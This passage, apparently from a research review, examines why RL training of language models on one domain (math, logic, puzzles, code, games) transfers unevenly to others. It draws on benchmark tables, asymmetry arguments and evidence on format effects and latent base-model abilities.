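| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

All four kinds of training raised MATH-500 scores from about 40 percent to between 58 and 66 percent. Puzzles helped least, but still produced 71 percent of the gain from mathematics training. By contrast, training on knights and knaves raised the logic score from 21 to 98 percent, while no other source raised it above 33. Only puzzle training raised the puzzle score above 7 percent.

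The GPQA scores are the hardest to trust. The model started at about 10 percent, although random guessing on four-option questions would score 25. After training on mathematics or logic it still scored below 22 percent, and it may have improved only by giving more answers in a readable form. The MATH-500 scores also depend on the test settings. In a separate final evaluation, the copy trained on mathematics scored 82.8 percent, 16.5 points more than in the checks during training.

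### Why a symmetric measure fails

Logic training raised mathematics scores by 24.2 points, while mathematics training raised logic scores by 9.0. In each of the other five pairs of domains, the gains in the two directions also differ by at least 9 points. If transfer depended only on a symmetric similarity measure, such as cosine similarity, which gives two domains the same score in either order, the gains would be equal in both directions.

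Adding separate terms for the source and the target, as Goudarzi and colleagues did for topics and methods, makes the idea more flexible:

gain(*A* → *B*) = *μ* + *u*(*A*) + *v*(*B*) + *s*(*A*, *B*).

As before, *μ* is an average, *u* and *v* are the general effects of the source and the target, and *s* is the symmetric similarity. If this version is right, the gains around a loop of three domains should add up to the same total in both directions, because each domain is a source once and a target once, and the three similarities are the same. From puzzles to science to mathematics and back to puzzles, the gains add up to 43.1 points. In the opposite direction, they add up to 29.5.

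The other three loops differ by 3 to 10 points, and some of this is noise, since the starting score on MATH-500 varied between 36.4 and 41.8 percent across the four runs. The extra terms therefore explain most of the results. The MATH-500 score rises after almost any training, while the puzzle score rises almost only after training on puzzles, regardless of how similar the source and target tasks are.

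The order of training matters too. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and then science, it scored 83.3 percent on mathematics and 40.8 percent on science. Training in the reverse order gave 77.8 and 25.4 percent. The two subjects are equally similar in either order, so similarity alone can't explain the difference.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, found another one-way pattern. They used RL to train copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, on code, or on questions from fields such as law, finance and medicine. Training on mathematics helped with code and vice versa, but neither helped with the other fields. Training on the other fields did help with mathematics and code. The paper calls mathematics and code "structured" and the other fields "unstructured", and concludes that transfer requires similar reasoning patterns. That explains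 why training on mathematics didn't help with law, but not why training on the unstructured fields helped with mathematics and code.

Someone who holds the shared-method view could reply that similarity should not be symmetric. Suppose one domain needs calculation and checking, and another needs both of these plus hypothesizing and backtracking. Training on the first would cover only half the operations needed in the second, although training on the second would cover all those needed in the first. He and colleagues found something like this with data structures, where training on basic skills gave only small gains on harder tasks that also required new operations, while training directly on those tasks gave much larger gains. To explain the sixteen gains this way, researchers would have to list the operations in each domain and measure the coverage in each direction, which Yang and colleagues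 did not do.

### From puzzles to mathematics

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, looked for such operations in a model's written reasoning. They started with an instruction-tuned version of OLMo 3 7B, which already had a good deal of mathematical knowledge, and trained it further only on four kinds of grid puzzle. Because the model could not solve these puzzles at first, they fine-tuned it on correct solutions from a DeepSeek model. They then used GSPO, an RL method related to GRPO. In a second version of the RL stage, they added a novelty bonus, an extra reward for correct solutions that the fine-tuned model was unlikely to write.

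The table gives the scores on two sets of competition problems. Both RL versions start from the fine-tuned model.

| Score (%) | OlymMATH-Hard, Pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard, Pass@32 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before puzzle training | 1.5 | 16.0 | 9.4 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuned on puzzles | 2.7 | 23.0 | 27.0 | 73.1 |
| Then RL | 2.8 | 29.0 | 29.6 | 75.4 |
| Then RL with novelty bonus | 3.2 | 36.0 | 28.5 | 76.7 |

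On AIME, almost all of the improvement came from fine-tuning. On OlymMATH-Hard, Pass@32 kept rising while Pass@1 barely moved. Out of 3,200 attempts (32 at each of 100 problems), the fine-tuned model got 86 right, the model with ordinary RL 91, and the one with the bonus 104. So the later gains in Pass@32 came mostly from spreading a similar number of correct attempts over more problems, and a few lucky attempts could account for part of them.

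To find out what had carried over, Maniparambil and colleagues divided the reasoning into short passages and used a classifier to give each passage one of nine labels. Eight are operations: planning, setting up notation, listing cases, hypothesizing, calculating, checking, backtracking and summarizing. The ninth is for filler and formatting. In the island puzzle, supposing that Bob is a knight is hypothesizing, comparing that supposition with Ann's statement is checking, and dropping it is backtracking.

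| Average per attempt on OlymMATH-Hard | Before | Fine-tuned | RL | RL with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesizing | 0.02 | 2.02 | 0.59 | 1.20 |
| Backtracking | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Check–calculate–check–calculate–check sequences | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Longest run of setup, calculation and checking | 1.39 | 3.17 | 6.63 | 4.14 |

Fine-tuning on puzzle solutions introduced hypothesizing and backtracking into the model's writing about mathematics. Ordinary RL then removed most of the backtracking and joined calculation and checking into longer chains. The bonus restored the backtracking and shortened the chains. Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that the model with the bonus solves more problems because it can abandon an approach that isn't working.

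The evidence for this last step is thin. On the 16 problems that only the model with the bonus solved, hypothesizing and backtracking occurred close together in 3 of the 24 successful attempts and 8 of the 488 failed ones. This combination was much more common in the successes, but most successes lacked it. Maniparambil and colleagues call their analysis diagnostic, not a causal proof.

A simpler possibility is that the model improved mainly by learning to keep working on a problem. Its attempts at OlymMATH-Hard contained an average of 2.8 labeled passages before fine-tuning and 19.6 afterwards, because the puzzle solutions used for fine-tuning were very long. Fine-tuning on equally long solutions that never backtrack would help separate the two explanations.

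### What coding data contributes

Code is a natural place to look for transferable methods because a program states every step exactly. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) rewrote problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces as everyday questions that kept the underlying procedure but contained nothing that looked like programming. For example, a contest problem about the largest number of overlapping intervals might become a question about how many meeting rooms an office needs. They ran a correct program for each problem, recorded values at intermediate points, and had a language model turn this record into a solution in words.

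The table gives average scores on four mathematics benchmarks (GSM8K, an altered version of GSM8K, MATH and AIME).

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 66.7 |
| SFT, original contest problems | 43.4 | 45.0 |
| SFT, rewritten problems | 65.0 | 69.1 |
| RL, original contest problems | 65.1 | 67.3 |
| RL, rewritten problems | 69.0 | 69.4 |
| RL, mathematics problems | 68.3 | 69.9 |

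With RL, the rewritten coding problems improved mathematics performance about as much as mathematics problems did. The original contest problems barely helped with RL and badly hurt mathematics performance with SFT. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to memorized code. When they gave an untrained Qwen3 model the original problems, it tried to write code in 38.7 percent of its responses and got 23.8 percent of the answers right. With the rewritten versions, it tried to write code in 0.7 percent of its responses and got 42.2 percent of the answers right. This agrees with the planning experiments of Lin and colleagues, in which a shared algorithm was not enough for transfer when the form of the problem changed.

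The gains are modest, though. AIME alone accounts for two thirds of the smaller model's 4.8-point improvement with RL. The average for general reasoning rose by 3.8 points, but only by 2.5 without a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues made themselves. The scores listed for two rival methods are identical to those for the original contest problems, so they add no independent comparison.

In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B with RL on 100 coding problems, 100 mathematics problems or 100 games from a collection of over 360 drawn with text symbols. They then tested the copies on 31 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated reasoning problems. With up to about 32,000 tokens per answer, the untrained model scored 56.0 percent, the copy trained on code 59.0, the one trained on mathematics 62.3 and the one trained on games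 63.5.

The copy trained on code came last, but it also learned more slowly and erratically in its own domain, so it may have had less to transfer. The lead of games over mathematics is also uncertain, because each kind of training had only one run and the copy trained on mathematics did better when answers were limited to about 2,000 or 8,000 tokens. The results by category don't follow obvious similarities between tasks either. The copy trained on games did better on algebra, while the copy trained on mathematics did better on geometry.

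Some of the improvement probably comes from finishing within the token limit. The model hit the limit on 22.6 percent of attempts before game training and 6.5 percent after. That drop of 16 points is more than twice the gain in accuracy. Game training also made no clear difference on mathematics competitions (78.6 percent before, 78.4 after) or on two tests of software engineering. The OLMo model in the puzzle study had far more room to improve, which may explain why the two studies seem to disagree.

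### Which single tasks transfer

Domains such as "puzzles" contain very different tasks. Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026), in *REASONING CORE*, tested 95 Reasoning Gym tasks separately. For each, they trained models with 360 million and 1 billion parameters for 300 steps on ordinary training text mixed with examples of the task, then measured how much better the models predicted the correct answers to other problems.

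Tasks that the smaller model could hardly learn usually helped little on other tasks. After training, it got at most 5 percent of the possible reward on 45 of the 95 tasks and at least 90 percent on only 6. Tasks that it learned partly seemed to transfer better than those it had mastered, though this difference is borderline. Sileo and colleagues suggest that mastery may mean only that the model has learned a narrow range of answers. How well the model learned a task only weakly predicted transfer, since its final reward had a correlation of 0.23 with the benefit on BIG-Bench Hard.

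The form of the examples mattered too. Tasks with longer answers helped less on BIG-Bench Hard, and tasks with long questions most harmed the prediction of ordinary text. Grid tasks such as sudoku did poorly even after accounting for length, although grid puzzles improved the OLMo model's mathematics. The OLMo model was trained on long solutions in words, while these models were trained only on finished answers.

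Sileo and colleagues also trained models on faithful records of a correct algorithm for parsing and for finding paths through graphs. This transferred less well than training on the answer alone, even when the records were shortened. The result seems to conflict with the shared-method view, because if models learn methods from solution steps, training on the records should transfer better. But the test measured how well a model predicts an answer without writing any steps first, so models had little chance to use a procedure they had learned. Liang, Yuan and Zhou let their model write out its steps and found that answer-only training was much worse.

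The ranking of tasks also changed with the base model. Sileo and colleagues found that 88 percent of pairs of Reasoning Gym tasks were in the same order for two sizes of the same model family, but only about 70 percent were when either size was compared with a model from another family. For 18 tasks from another collection, the agreement between families was about 35 percent, below the 50 percent expected by chance. A property of the tasks alone can't explain these reversals, or why the same mathematics training had opposite effects on the two models Cheng and colleagues studied.

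### Naming the shared skill afterwards

When training in one domain helps in another, researchers can nearly always find something the two have in common. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that a model trained on games did poorly at games but improved by 21.8 percent on algebra, and suggests that skills in satisfying constraints transferred. If geometry had improved instead, spatial reasoning would have been an equally good explanation. Such explanations are circular if the only evidence for the shared skill is the transfer it is supposed to explain.

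To avoid this, researchers need to identify the shared structure without looking at the transfer scores, and describe it specifically enough to make a prediction that could fail. Hu and colleagues met the first condition by sorting the domains before training. Their prediction succeeded in one direction and failed in the other. Maniparambil and colleagues also had a reason in advance to expect transfer, since writers on problem solving had long held that puzzles and mathematics both involve search, planning and checking. The study's labels don't depend on whether an answer is correct. But calculation and checking occur in almost any reasoning task, so no one could have used these labels to predict that puzzles would help more than, say, legal questions.

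Labels for more specific skills might work better. *Vero* (2026) labels the skills models use to reason about images and finds that they vary with the training task. Training on charts leads models to read axes, and training on spatial tasks leads them to use mental simulation. *Vero* concludes that transfer of such low-level skills between domains is "not guaranteed".

Another approach compares how training changes the model, rather than comparing written solutions. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a separate copy of a robot-control model on each of ten tasks and measures how closely the resulting parameter changes align. Tasks with well-aligned changes also tend to have similar patterns of transfer. The measure doesn't use transfer scores, so this result was not guaranteed. However, the measure requires training on both tasks first, and it doesn't show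 which steps they share. It also gives the same value in both directions, so it can't explain one-way transfer by itself.

The strongest tests of shared structure are still narrower experiments in which researchers build problems to share a chosen method or set of operations. Goudarzi and colleagues did this for topics within mathematics, and He and colleagues did it for data structures. No comparable experiment covers mathematics, science, logic and puzzles together.

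### Abilities already present in the base model

Yang and colleagues explain their results differently. They suspect that Qwen3-4B-Base saw a lot of mathematics in pretraining, somewhat less science, and few logic problems or puzzles of these kinds. Any training could then bring out mathematical ability the model already had, but it would need to train directly on logic and puzzles to improve at them. This would explain the asymmetry without assuming any similarity between domains. However, they did not measure the pretraining data, and they acknowledge that they can't separate this cause from shared knowledge or the training algorithm's behavior.

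Experiments with useless rewards support the idea. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that random or incorrect rewards still raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500. Such rewards contain no information about how to solve a problem, so the gain can't come from a method learned in training. The paper attributes much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning to the model adapting to the prompt template, and suggests that the model may have memorized some of the test problems. Llama 3.1 8B eventually got worse with the same rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) likewise finds that useless rewards helped a Llama model on only certain kinds of task, so what training can bring out depends on both the model and the task.

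Training on tasks unlike mathematics can still improve performance in mathematics. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), RL on ordinary chat requests, with another model scoring the responses, improved mathematics and code almost as much as RL on mathematics did. Training on mathematics or code, with a program checking the answers, improved open-ended writing much less. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), RL enabled a small Qwen model to solve 29 GSM8K problems that it had previously got wrong, though before RL it could already solve all of them within 64 attempts.

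Part of the measured gain from training comes only from giving answers in the expected format. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) rescored the outputs of four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each a base model and the same model after RL on mathematics. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the average gain was 22.5 points with standard scoring software, but 4.0 points with software that also recognized answers stated in ordinary text. Format made almost no difference on free-form mathematics scored by software that reads only boxed answers, because both models in each pair already boxed their answers. It also made almost no difference for one pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained with a different recipe. The finding is most relevant to the GPQA results of Yang and colleagues, where scores started below chance.

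Bringing out existing abilities can't fully explain the results. A rise from 21 to 98 percent on knights and knaves is hard to attribute to format. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) finds that RL can teach behavior that the base model almost never produces, if the reward is correct and gives frequent enough feedback. It also finds that behavior is much easier to learn if the base model already produces it fairly often.

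The two explanations can also overlap. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) notes that base models already backtrack and check their work to some extent. Puzzle training could make these operations more frequent, which would be both transfer of a shared operation and the release of an existing ability. Repeating the four-domain experiment with random rewards would help show how much the content of the source matters, because it would give a baseline for each target. If logic training raised MATH-500 by 24 points with correct rewards and by 20 with random ones, shared reasoning could explain at most 4 points of the gain.
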